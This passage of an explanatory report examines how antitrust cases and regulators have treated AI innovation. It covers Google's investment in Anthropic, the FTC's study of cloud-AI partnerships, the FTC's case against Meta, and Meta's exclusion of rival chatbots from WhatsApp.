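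The appeal could undo all of this or extend it. Google argues against the verdict that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The states say that unless the court bans payments, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of its past conduct (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). They might have in mind deals like the Gemini agreement with Samsung, though that deal would harm innovation only if Samsung were taking Google's money instead of a better offer or a better product.

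Europe may provide a comparison sooner. In July 2026 EU regulators ordered Google to open its services to rival search engines and to OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Gulf Times' *Google required to open up to AI, search engine rivals* (2026). Google asked a court in September to suspend the order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). If the order survives and chatbots get Google's data in Europe first, researchers could check whether their answers to rare questions improve faster there than in the United States.

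## How the cases treated AI investments

Besides paying Samsung to carry Gemini, Google can spend search profits on AI by buying shares in AI companies. The plaintiffs in the search case at first wanted the court to stop these purchases. Google's best-known holding was in Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude competes with Gemini.

### The proposal to make Google sell

On 20 November 2024 the Justice Department and the states proposed that Google sell its AI investments and make no new ones. The ban on new investments, quoted in the law firm Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments*, covered "any company that controls a search access point or an AI product". The plaintiffs argued that such companies were "potential entrants" into search and "reasonably anticipated competitive threats" to search engines. They wanted Google to sell its stake in Anthropic because Anthropic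 might one day take search users from Google and a part-owner could hinder that, so their argument did not depend on Google having already slowed Claude's development.

Google answered that the proposal would "chill our investment in artificial intelligence" and harm American technological leadership. It also said that national security required it to keep its stakes. Google owned the shares and wanted to buy more, so these objections were predictable.

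### Anthropic's objection

In February 2025 Anthropic asked the court not to force Google to sell its investment in the company. (Mintz quotes the filing but identifies Anthropic only as a company in which Google invests.) Anthropic argued that a forced sale would lower its market value and make it harder to develop products and "remain competitive in the tight race at the AI frontier". It said its much larger rivals would then gain market power, which it called "the very injury to competition" that the plaintiffs wanted to cure.

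Anthropic was defending one of its main backers, so it was unlikely to tell a judge that Google's money came with harmful conditions. The first step of its argument is also not obvious, because a company neither gains nor loses cash when a shareholder sells existing shares. The harm would have come later, if a hurried sale had lowered the price at which Anthropic could raise new money. The ban on future investments was probably the greater threat, because it would have stopped Google from providing any more funds.

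The point about larger rivals is stronger, because a remedy that weakened Claude would not have restrained OpenAI, the market leader. OpenAI calculated that in December 2024 it had about 85% of the US chatbot market and Claude had 3%, figures that Mehta later cited.

### From a forced sale to a notice

The plaintiffs dropped the forced sale from their proposal on 7 March 2025. In their *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), they wrote that evidence they had gathered since November pointed to a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". They did not spell out the consequences or describe the evidence, for which Anthropic's warning is an obvious candidate. They still worried that Google might "use its sizable capital to exercise influence in AI companies", so they asked the court to make Google notify them before it invested in, collaborated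 with or acquired a competitor or potential competitor in search or search ads.

The law firm Mintz offered a political explanation for the change. The Biden administration made the first proposal and the Trump administration made the second, and Mintz saw the revision as the first concrete sign that the new officials would regulate AI more lightly. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the revised proposal still demanded that Google sell Chrome and end nearly all search payments, so the new officials were not being lenient with Google in general. They may have been more lenient toward AI, found the evidence persuasive, or both.

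Advance notice of AI investments would have burdened Google little and given the government a lot of information. US merger law already requires companies to report many large acquisitions before completing them, but it mainly covers voting shares, and Google's shares in Anthropic reportedly had no votes.

In September 2025 Judge Mehta rejected even the reporting requirement, writing that it "bears no relationship to Google's anticompetitive conduct". He had found that Google broke the law through its distribution contracts, not by investing in rivals, so he could reject the requirement without deciding whether such investments cause harm.

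His finding that AI companies had plenty of capital is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's objection. Other investors would presumably have bought Google's shares in Anthropic and funded its next round, though computing power might have been harder to replace than money.

### How a stake can slow a rival or help it

An investor with votes or a board seat can steer a rival away from the investor's own market. Even without votes, the investor may learn the rival's plans early enough to copy them, which gives the rival less reason to innovate. If the investor also sells computing power, it can require the rival to spend the investment on the investor's cloud, which may make it expensive for the rival to switch providers.

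The investor may also compete less hard itself, because it shares in its rival's losses. Suppose an improvement to Gemini would cost Google 95 and bring in 100, of which 60 comes out of Anthropic's profits. Without a stake in Anthropic, Google gains 5 and makes the improvement. With a 14% stake, it also loses about 8 on its shares, so it would be about 3 worse off and drops the improvement. If only 10 of the 100 came from Anthropic, the shares would lose 1.4 and Google would still go ahead. The second case looks more like the chatbot business of late 2024, when Claude had 3% of the market, but the effect grows as the rival gets larger.

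The same stake gives Google a reason to help Anthropic, since Google keeps 14% of the benefit. That reason was evidently not very strong in October 2024. Google already owned part of Anthropic when Google staff wrote the presentation about giving it search results no better than ordinary cloud customers got, and perhaps worse.

An investment by a large platform can also help innovation by giving a start-up capital and computing power. Training a leading model requires a great deal of both before the model brings in any revenue. A cloud company can supply computing at a discount in return for shares or a promise of future business. Without such an investor, a start-up might train a smaller model or train it later. The effect of a stake on innovation therefore depends on what the start-up could have got elsewhere and what the investor asked for in exchange.

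### The FTC's study of three partnerships

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) provides the best evidence on these terms. The agency voted to release this staff study on 17 January 2025, while the forced sale was still under consideration. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to supply information even when it has no specific law enforcement purpose. In January 2024 it ordered all five companies to provide information on their agreements, their reasons for making them, the effects on product releases and their own analyses of competition. The companies sent material until September 2024, including strategy papers and board meeting notes, which are the kinds of documents that could show whether a product had been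 suppressed.

The staff set the investments beside the cloud spending that the AI companies had promised in return, using figures from press reports and company announcements:

| Partnership | Investment | Promised spending on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, leaving out any promise tied to the latest $4 billion invested |
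| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

On these figures, Anthropic had promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested in it. The staff called this "circular spending". Circular spending reduces the investor's risk. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

The partnerships also gave the cloud companies information about their AI partners. At least one received advance notice of its partner's important decisions. One tracked its partner's weekly revenue, and another planned to train its models on the output of its partner's model. Some arrangements let engineers from one company work inside the other. One AI company "continues to feel competitive threat from" its cloud partner, according to the cloud company's own document. Another document mentions the risk of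 a partner "cloning" research.

This fits the worry about access to plans fairly well. But the FTC had to protect trade secrets, so its staff usually attributed a term to "at least one" partnership without naming it, and readers mostly can't tell which terms applied to Google and Anthropic. Having access to a rival's plans is also different from using them to slow the rival down.

### Lost and delayed products

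The study names no AI product that an investment delayed or killed. Three of its findings do bear on the question.

In at least one partnership, the AI company could not release a new model itself before the model was available on its partner's cloud. It also could not offer substantially better models to its own direct customers. Such terms can delay a launch if the cloud company isn't ready, and they make a direct business less attractive to build. However, the staff gave no example of a delayed launch, and a cloud company that earns money from each new model has good reason to make it available quickly.

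The second finding is that one cloud company apparently did less in-house work on generative AI because it owned a stake in a partner. Its executives agreed in a meeting that "double-spend[ing]" on generative AI made no sense, given what they had already invested in that partner. Google was developing Gemini at the time, so the remark more likely came from Microsoft or Amazon, though the redactions make this uncertain.

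It is harder to say whether the public lost anything, because two teams doing the same work may find different things or may duplicate each other's results. Another document, however, describes partnerships as a "bridge until our own model is competitive", which suggests that the company still planned to compete with its own model. By the end of 2024, all three cloud companies offered their own models, including Amazon's Nova and Microsoft's Phi. Their investments in AI developers did not keep them out of the business, though they may have delayed some companies' entry.

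The third finding is about companies outside the partnerships. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing to train models and "bring their Generative AI products to market". The staff saw signs that the partnerships' own needs may at times have left too little computing for others. If so, investments that sped up OpenAI or Anthropic may have slowed smaller companies. But chips were scarce everywhere that year, and a large AI company would have bought a lot of computing without any equity deal. The study has no figures showing who got the chips and why, so it cannot establish whether the partnerships were responsible.

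There is better evidence that the investments brought products to market sooner. By 2020 Microsoft had built OpenAI a supercomputer that Microsoft ranked among the five largest publicly known in the world. OpenAI's GPT-4 then powered the Bing chatbot, and Google hurried to announce Bard because Bing's launch was approaching. So at least one of these partnerships produced a competitor to Google Search, which the court in the search case found had few. But Microsoft was a distant second in search and had backed OpenAI partly because it feared Google's lead. A dominant company that invests in a possible challenger has more to protect, so the example offers little reassurance about Google's investment in Anthropic.

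The staff also discussed a newer kind of deal, in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the start-up. Google made one with Character.AI in August 2024. The deal brought back Noam Shazeer, who had left Google to co-found Character.AI, and he became one of three people leading the work on Gemini. This probably helped Gemini and hurt Character.AI. Before the deal, Shazeer had publicly called Google too risk-averse in developing AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the FTC cites. His criticism supports the view that Google kept its early chatbots from the public out of caution, though as co-founder of a new rival he had a reason to criticize Google.

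### How far the study goes

The staff wrote that the study was not a formal legal or economic analysis. They had documents only from the five companies and wrote that assessing the effect on competition would require evidence from others in the market. They therefore listed "areas to watch", such as access to computing, the cost of switching suppliers and the use of sensitive information.

Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the study but objected even to this part. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), which Holyoak joined, calls it speculation that readers should skip or read with "tremendous skepticism". The statement also urges the agency to ensure that large technology companies do not control AI innovators in order to "blunt any potential competitive threats". Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, went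 further than the staff. In the FTC's press release, Khan said that such partnerships can tie AI companies to one supplier, keep start-ups from getting what they need to build AI, and expose sensitive information. The documents best support the claim about sensitive information. The staff had mostly written "could" and "might" about the other two, and Ferguson was right that three partnerships are a weak basis for conclusions about an industry.

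Britain's Competition and Markets Authority also opened inquiries into both of Anthropic's partnerships in 2024 and had closed them by the time the FTC published. In November 2024, reporters learned that the FTC had opened a separate and much broader investigation of Microsoft, which included its cloud and AI businesses. The FTC has not brought a monopolization suit against Microsoft since then, so no court has tested whatever evidence it collected.

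### Google and Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic has since disclosed more about Google's position in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October in preparation for selling shares to the public. According to the filing, Anthropic's Class N shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners" and carry no votes except where the law requires them. A company owned by the founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust would generally elect most of the directors. Google therefore has little formal power to steer Anthropic away from search or anything else.

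Google's economic stake is much larger. In mid-November, before setting a final price, Anthropic projected that Google would own 13.7% of the company after the offering and Amazon 14.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). The projection included Google buying about $10 billion in Class N shares, though a contractual limit on its ownership could reduce that purchase. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can also tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. These sums may overlap, because any share purchase would reduce the amount available under a separate financing facility (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use*, 2026).

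Anthropic redacted the revenue targets in the public copy of the contract, but any revenue target rewards Anthropic for selling more, including to customers who might otherwise choose Gemini. An investor that wanted to hold Claude back would be unlikely to include one in its contract. The targets could still push Anthropic towards products that sell quickly and away from slower research, which would be a much subtler effect on innovation.

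In June, Fortune (2026) put Google's stake at roughly 14% and Anthropic's value at $965 billion, so the shares the plaintiffs had wanted Google to sell were worth about $135 billion. In hindsight, Anthropic would probably have found buyers for them in 2025. But its growth since then may be partly due to the money and chips that Google kept supplying, and nobody can say how much the company would have grown after a forced sale.

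Google's practical influence over Anthropic now comes more from what it sells to Anthropic and on Anthropic's behalf than from its shares. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). At least $110 billion of its commitments are to Amazon's cloud and run until April 2036 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026)). Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic told investors that the three companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

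If Google wanted to slow Claude, it could deliver chips late or give Gemini a better place in its marketplace. Either would reduce Google's sales and the value of its shares in Anthropic. Anthropic could move some of the work to Amazon or Microsoft, but software written for one company's chips often needs rewriting for another's. In 2020 OpenAI was apparently still moving its systems to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after agreeing to do so, which suggests roughly how long a supplier's refusal could delay a product.

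## The FTC's own record on Google, Meta and Amazon

The FTC did not accuse anyone of breaking the law in its study of AI partnerships. But the agency's lawyers have argued that Google, Meta and Amazon each weakened innovation through their conduct. That argument was tested most fully in court in the Meta case, which the FTC lost.

### The Google inquiry and the 2025 brief

The FTC began investigating Google's search business in 2011. In August 2012 its staff lawyers sent the commissioners a memorandum, half of which the agency released to the Wall Street Journal by mistake in 2015. The lawyers recommended suing Google over three practices: copying reviews and other material from specialised sites such as Yelp into its own results, making it hard for advertisers to run the same campaigns on other search engines, and using contracts to restrict the search ads that many websites could take from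 rivals. They did not recommend suing over the best-known complaint, that Google ranked its own specialised services above competitors', partly because they thought the ranking changes had also improved Google's results.

The copying charge was most clearly about innovation. The lawyers reasoned that a site has less reason to pay for new reviews if it expects Google to take them. Publishers now make much the same complaint about AI Overviews.

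The agency's economists advised against a suit. In January 2013 the commissioners closed the inquiry, and Google promised to let sites opt out of the copying and to loosen its rules for advertisers. The three practices did not include default placement, over which the Justice Department sued in 2020. The FTC's economists had expected people to keep searching mainly on computers. So even if the commissioners had followed their lawyers' advice, the suit might not have challenged the contracts that a court later ruled illegal. That makes it hard to argue that the FTC's caution in 2013 delayed chatbots.

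The FTC returned to Google search in May 2025, this time in support of the Justice Department. Google had warned that giving rivals its search data would endanger users' privacy. The FTC responded in a brief to Judge Mehta that the proposed safeguards were sound and resembled those in its own privacy orders. It added that stronger competition might push Google to protect privacy better. This last point concerns quality, but the brief mainly addressed whether data sharing would be safe, not what new products it might bring.

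### The claim against Meta

In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, over two purchases the agency had cleared years earlier. Facebook bought the photo app Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and the messaging app WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014, according to MediaPost's *FTC Petitions Appeals Court To Revive Monopoly Charge Against Meta*. The FTC argued that both could have become serious rivals to Facebook, and that without that threat Meta had less need to improve, so users got worse apps, weaker privacy and fewer new features than competition would have brought.

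Part of this claim concerned the replacement effect inside a single company. Koenig (2026) reports in *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit* that the FTC accused Meta of deliberately stifling both apps' growth so that they would not draw people away from Facebook. Kevin Systrom, who co-founded Instagram, testified that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had held back resources for this reason. Such testimony could in principle identify features that came late, but it could not show how Instagram would have fared on its own, without Facebook's engineers and advertising system.

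Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in November 2025 because the FTC had not proved that the company still held a monopoly. He excluded WhatsApp from his analysis because both sides agreed that it was outside the relevant market. He therefore never had to decide any of this, and his ruling is not a finding that the purchases did no harm to innovation.

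### Evidence that quality had fallen

The FTC tried to prove Meta's monopoly power directly, without relying on market shares. The usual direct proof is a price well above the competitive level, but Facebook and Instagram are free. The FTC therefore argued that their quality-adjusted price had risen, meaning that the apps had become worse while remaining free.

The FTC's first example was ads. Between 2014 and 2022, Meta tripled the share of posts in Facebook's mobile feed that were ads. Boasberg agreed that users dislike ads but found that the dislike is slight. Users shown no ads spent only 7% more time on Facebook, and fewer than 0.01% of users in Europe have paid for an ad-free version. He also found that the ads had become more relevant, since users increasingly bought or subscribed to what they saw advertised. In his view, Meta could show more ads because each one bothered users less.

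The FTC also cited surveys in which users' opinion of Meta had fallen over the years. Boasberg found that the scores mostly tracked news coverage. They rose when Zuckerberg announced he would give much of his wealth to charity, and they varied widely between countries where the apps were identical.

The charge closest to suppressed innovation was that Meta had underinvested in posts from friends and family, which users said they wanted. In internal documents, Meta attributed the shortage to users posting less. When Facebook showed some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less, the time each group spent on the app hardly changed. By contrast, Instagram users who had Reels, Meta's short videos from strangers, spent 48% more time in the app than a group from whom Meta withheld them.

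Boasberg gave more weight to what people did than to what they said in surveys. This is common in antitrust cases, but time spent is a debatable measure of quality. A better search engine lets people leave sooner, and many people later regret spending an evening watching videos.

The FTC's remaining direct evidence had less to do with innovation. The FTC argued that Meta's profits had exceeded its cost of capital for longer than competition would allow. Boasberg replied that good ad technology, good management or risky research that paid off could also explain the profits, and that the FTC's experts had not ruled out these explanations. The FTC also showed that Meta gives more ads to people who tolerate them better. Boasberg mostly accepted this, but pointed out that cinemas offering student discounts also charge some customers more than others without being monopolies.

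Boasberg found it impossible to believe that users would prefer the apps of a decade ago. That is the wrong comparison for judging suppressed innovation, because an app can improve every year and still be worse than it would have been with a strong rival. He recognised this, but wrote that "Direct proof that a product is worse than some unknown counterfactual is elusive", and that such harm was best considered after the FTC had proved a monopoly. The FTC never proved one, so the court never compared the apps with what they would have been with a strong rival, which is the comparison that matters most for innovation.

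### AI recommendation and the arrival of TikTok

AI was central to Boasberg's account of the market, though he meant systems that recommend videos, not chatbots. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 with a feed that used AI to predict which video each person would most want to watch next, regardless of who made it. Boasberg called this the app's "breakthrough innovation" and wrote that traditional social networks had not yet explored it. Meta copied the idea, adding Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends.

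Copying it was expensive. Meta had to train and run a large AI model, redesign its video player and build tools for video creators. It spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024. It also gave up advertising revenue, because Reels carried fewer ads than the rest of its apps. TikTok estimated that this would cost Meta 6% of its ad revenue in 2022. Boasberg reasoned that a monopolist insulated from competition would not have needed to spend so much to keep up.

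But some of the same evidence fits the replacement effect rather well. In 2018 Facebook was debating whether to invest more in video and whether video would take time away from its older features. When YouTube went offline for 90 minutes that October, Facebook use jumped. One executive wrote that YouTube "cannibalizes us already", and the episode helped persuade the company to put billions into video. Facebook worried less about competing with itself once it could see that an outsider was taking its users anyway. The monopolist in the chatbot example behaves the same way, but no disclosed document about LaMDA shows that reasoning so clearly.

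It is unknown how much delay the worry caused. Boasberg attributed the shift to video partly to faster mobile networks, cheaper data and better AI, so the same product might have failed a few years earlier. There is also no sign that the purchases caused the hesitation. An independent Instagram might have built a feed like TikTok's before 2018, or it might have remained an app for sharing photos.

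By 2025 more than 170 million Americans were using TikTok each month. To judge how closely it and YouTube competed with Meta, Boasberg relied heavily on what people did when one of the apps became unavailable or more costly to use:

| Event | What people did |
|---|---|
| YouTube outage, 2018 | Spent 7% more time on Facebook |
| India's ban on TikTok, 2020 | After nine months, spent over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram, compared with no change and a rise of about 25% in a weighted average of similar countries |
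| Meta outage, 2021 | Turned most to TikTok, then to YouTube |
| TikTok offline in the United States for about half a day, January 2025 | Spent 58% to 72% more time on Instagram and 10% to 12% more on Facebook |
| Experiment paying people $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram | Moved more of that time to YouTube than to any other app |

Boasberg concluded that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market as Meta's apps, and that Meta had about 30% of the time people spent in that market. Even with YouTube excluded, Meta's share would have been at most 54%, and the Supreme Court has never found monopoly power in a company with a share below 75%.

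The table is good evidence of competition in 2025 but weak evidence about earlier innovation. India, where TikTok is unavailable, is a poor test of whether Meta improves its apps more slowly without TikTok as a competitor. Meta offers the same apps everywhere, so Indian users get whatever improvements TikTok forces it to make in other countries.

### The appeal

The FTC appealed in January 2026 and filed its opening brief in May. The FTC Act lets the agency seek an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Boasberg took this to mean that Meta had to be a monopolist at the time of his decision. The FTC's main legal argument is that it needed to prove a monopoly only as of December 2020, when it sued, and it calls TikTok's growth since then "irrelevant", as MediaPost reports. It also maintains that TikTok does not meaningfully serve people who want to share things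 with friends and family.

The FTC warns that Boasberg's reading would prevent courts from remedying past violations that "threaten to recur or continue to cause harm" (quoted in MLex, *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026)). Economists supporting the FTC add that a monopolist could draw out a lawsuit until its market changed and collect monopoly profits in the meantime (*Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026)). This is a serious worry for any case about AI, where a new product can transform a market between the complaint and the trial. Boasberg's rule still makes some sense for injunctions, because there is less to gain from breaking up a company that has already lost its power, but whether Meta held back innovation in 2016 does not depend on TikTok's popularity in 2025.

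The economists' other main objection is that Boasberg committed the Cellophane fallacy, named after a 1956 Supreme Court case about the wrapping material. Suppose competition would keep ads to 10% of a feed, but a monopolist shows 20% and stops there because any more would drive too many people to TikTok. Someone who tests the market at 20% will find that TikTok is a close substitute and wrongly conclude that there is no monopoly. But the monopolist could double its ads from 10% without losing many users, so TikTok did not keep ads at the competitive level.

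Boasberg had anticipated this and answered that the fallacy would not change which apps people turned to first, or how many turned to Meta when TikTok was down. He also thought that ads had too little effect on people's behaviour to distort the results much. The economists instead consider the 7% figure consistent with monopoly power, because a company that would gain so little use by removing its ads does better to keep them. But the figure is just as consistent with ads that hardly anyone minds. On either reading, the figure is not evidence about features that Meta failed to build.

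Meta's August response relies mainly on Boasberg's finding that people treat TikTok and YouTube as substitutes for its apps, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*. Meta also calls the FTC's reading of the statute unprecedented and contrary to recent Supreme Court precedent (MLex's *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case* (2026)). Economists supporting Meta argue that the FTC can't dismiss the evidence of substitution without first showing prices above the market level (MLex's *Economists back Meta on appeal against US FTC monopolization claims* (2026)). On this argument, the FTC needs proof of high prices to discredit the substitution evidence, but that evidence is the main obstacle to proving that prices were high.

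The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market law firm that supports Meta, argues that a monopoly which collapses during a lawsuit was never a monopoly. That goes too far, since a company can hold real power for years before a new technology takes it away. The foundation also warns that a ruling for the FTC would discourage future inventions, a loss that "won't be seen or felt". It may be right, but it relies on products that do not exist, and it has no more evidence than the FTC did of what such products would have been.

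The FTC looks unlikely to win on the facts, because appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's factual findings. But its argument about timing raises a question of law, on which the appeals judges owe Boasberg no deference. Even if the FTC wins, Koenig expects the case to go back to the trial court, by which time the apps will have changed again.

### The Amazon complaint

The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. They allege that its treatment of sellers keeps rival online shops from attracting enough sellers and shoppers to compete, and that this raises prices and stifles innovation. Their most concrete example is a programme that let sellers offer fast Prime delivery without using Amazon's warehouses. According to the complaint, Amazon closed it to new sellers because it feared that independent warehouses would also help rival shops. No AI product appears among the alleged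 losses. The nearest thing to AI in the complaint is a secret pricing algorithm, Project Nessie, which the FTC says Amazon used to raise prices when it predicted that other shops would follow. The alleged harm there comes from using software rather than keeping it from the public. The Meta appeal could affect this case because the FTC sued Amazon under the same provision on injunctions.

### What these cases can show about AI

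The best evidence about AI in the FTC's cases is Meta's response to TikTok. Like Google after ChatGPT, Meta released its own version only after an outsider had shown that people wanted the product. In both cases, it is unclear how much sooner the product would have arrived if there had been stronger rivals.

TikTok and ChatGPT also came from outside the companies that enforcers had been trying to protect, which were Instagram and WhatsApp for the FTC and mostly other search engines for the Justice Department. This suggests that controlling the nearest rivals does not stop a new kind of AI product from reaching the public. But TikTok and ChatGPT are the challengers that succeeded, and it is much harder to know what an independent Instagram might have built.

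To link Meta's purchases to delayed AI, a plaintiff would need records from between 2012 and 2018 showing that someone at Instagram or Facebook proposed AI-recommended video and that Meta rejected it to protect the older product. The only hint of this in Boasberg's opinion is the 2018 debate. He also made no finding about the WhatsApp purchase, so regulators examining Meta's rules for rival chatbots on WhatsApp cannot draw on his ruling.

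## Complaints that rival chatbots were shut out of phones and messaging apps

The WhatsApp dispute is a more direct case than any of the US government's five suits, because a dominant company removed finished AI products from an app where people were already using them. The counterfactual is also simpler than in the search case, since the chatbots would presumably have stayed on WhatsApp without Meta's new rule. It is less clear how much the removal hurt them, or whether anyone built less because of it. A second dispute, over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone, has produced hardly any public evidence.

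### How Meta closed WhatsApp to rivals

Shops and airlines answer customers on WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API, an interface that connects a company's software to the app. Schrepel (2026) writes in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* that Meta opened the API to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. Luzia, a general-purpose assistant from the Spanish company Elcano, launched on WhatsApp in April 2023. Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT followed in late 2024, and Perplexity in April 2025. People could message these chatbots in WhatsApp without installing another app.

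Meta had encouraged this. It told developers it was "making it easy for any developer to get started", according to the interim decision of the Italian Competition Authority (2025), which contains much of the public evidence in the dispute. Until November 2024 Meta charged chatbot companies for their conversations with users. Elcano says it paid about $5,000 a month at first and over $1 million a little more than a year later. Meta then made replies to users free for chatbot companies and other businesses.

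In March 2025 Meta began adding its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Europe. On 15 October it changed the terms of WhatsApp's API to bar AI companies from using it to offer their technology "when such technologies are the primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality". A restaurant could still take orders through a chatbot, but ChatGPT could not answer general questions. Meta kept the sole right to decide which services the rule covered. The rule applied to new services at once and to existing ones from 15 January 2026.

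From that day Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp in most of Europe. Italy was an exception because its competition authority had ordered Meta to suspend the rule. Crofts and Hirst (2026) reported in January that Italians could still use rivals such as Perplexity and Poke, an assistant from the Californian start-up Interaction, while Meta blocked them elsewhere in Europe.

### What the usage figures show

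The Italian decision gives usage figures from before the ban, but only as wide ranges, to protect trade secrets. In November 2025, ChatGPT had between 50,000 and 500,000 daily users on WhatsApp in Italy, and Meta AI had between 500,000 and a million. Meta AI could therefore have had anywhere from about the same number of users as ChatGPT to 20 times as many.

OpenAI told the Italian authority that most of its WhatsApp users had never tried ChatGPT before, and that nearly all of them used it only on WhatsApp. It said only a tiny fraction moved to its own app when urged to do so. OpenAI was asking for an order against Meta at the time, and the authority published no figures to support these statements.

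Luzia's experience is better evidence because it came before the dispute. In 2024 Elcano tried to move Luzia's users from WhatsApp to its own app, and its total monthly users fell by 50% to 60%. Elcano expected the ban to be worse, with a quarter to half of the WhatsApp users following Luzia elsewhere in the best case and at most a fifth in the worst. Meta replied that by late 2025 most people who used Luzia already did so in its own app. Both companies' claims could be true, since a company can lose half its users in a move and still rebuild its business around the app.

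An OpenAI planning document of 10 June 2025 also predates the ban. It describes WhatsApp as a place where people could try ChatGPT for the first time "before graduating them to the 1P app", meaning OpenAI's own app, and lists a defensive aim to "Counter Meta's distribution advantage". So OpenAI still saw value in being on WhatsApp, even though it had the best-known chatbot in the world. Most of the quoted parts of the plan are about finding users. They mention only one kind of use that would always be easier inside a messaging app, with translating messages as the example.

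No company or regulator appears to have published usage figures from after 15 January, although the Italian order created a useful comparison. For at least the first weeks after the ban, the same chatbots were available on WhatsApp in Italy but not in Spain or Germany. Weekly user counts from Luzia, Poke and Perplexity in the three countries would show how many users they lost because of the ban, and how many moved to the chatbots' own apps or to Meta AI. The companies must have these counts, and regulators have the power to ask for them.

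### Load, purpose and other routes

A Meta spokesperson defended the rule after the Italian order, saying that chatbots "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support", according to GDN Online. Meta also said that the API exists to let businesses talk to their customers, and that chatbots have plenty of other ways to reach people.

Most of the evidence about the load that chatbots put on Meta's systems is secret. Meta told the Italian authority that chatbots had caused interruptions even at low levels of use, but the published decision leaves out the details. OpenAI answered that a chatbot's message takes no more of Meta's resources than any other message, since OpenAI does the computing on its own machines. OpenAI had also offered to pay, and by its account, Meta replied that the matter concerned strategic rather than commercial priorities.

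The wording of the ban fits poorly with the argument about load. A message creates the same traffic whether the chatbot is a company's main service or just helps it sell something else, so a rule about load would more naturally limit the number of messages. Meta could fairly reply that general-purpose chatbots hold far longer conversations, and that its own assistant may not run through the business API.

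Meta's point about the API's purpose is stronger. Meta earns money when businesses send paid messages, and a chatbot that only answers questions sends only free replies, though Interaction said that Poke's messages fell into a paid category. But that supports charging chatbot companies, as Meta had done until a year earlier, rather than shutting them out.

Meta argued that chatbots had other ways to reach users, noting that the great majority had never been on WhatsApp. Elcano accepted that this was true of Gemini, Claude and Grok (from Elon Musk's xAI), but replied that it proved nothing about smaller companies without their own ways to reach people. Meta also said Italians were downloading the ChatGPT app 981,000 times a month, and calculated that the rule affected fewer than ten of about 600,000 business accounts using the API in the EU. The last figure means little, because a single account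 can serve millions of people, as ChatGPT's did.

Meta had described WhatsApp differently to investors, telling them in April 2025 that people used Meta AI more there than in any of its other apps. Zuckerberg doubted that people would use several assistants for exactly the same things, and expected an assistant that remembers its user to become harder to replace. These remarks weaken the argument that users can switch easily. They are weaker evidence that a rival needs WhatsApp, since Meta was bound to favour an app it owns.

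Meta and OpenAI each described chatbot use on WhatsApp as large or small to suit their argument. Meta called WhatsApp a marginal channel for chatbots but also said chatbots were overloading it. OpenAI cited tens of millions of users, a large part of them active every week, when it explained what it would lose, but "only a few million" when it discussed the load on WhatsApp.

### The price of coming back

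On 4 March 2026, after the European Commission had threatened an order, Meta let rivals back in for a fee. According to Schrepel, it was between €0.0490 and €0.1323 per message, depending on the recipient's country. Meta's old charges had been for conversations. A fee for each message is much harder on a chatbot, whose users ask one question after another. Over a 30-day month, one user would cost:

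| Replies per day | At the lowest rate | At the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | €2.94 | €7.94 |
| 10 | €14.70 | €39.69 |
| 30 | €44.10 | €119.07 |

A standard ChatGPT subscription costs about $20 a month, and most people use chatbots for free. Few companies could afford ten replies a day at these rates, let alone thirty. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no details. These figures support her claim for heavy users. They are weaker evidence for a chatbot that people use twice a day and that earns some money from each user, and Luzia had paid Meta large sums before.

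Meta then offered a month of free access from 13 May while it discussed a settlement with the Commission. If Meta honored this offer, the ban and the fee kept existing services off WhatsApp, or made staying there very expensive, for about four months. New services faced the same obstacles for about seven months.

### What the regulators have found so far

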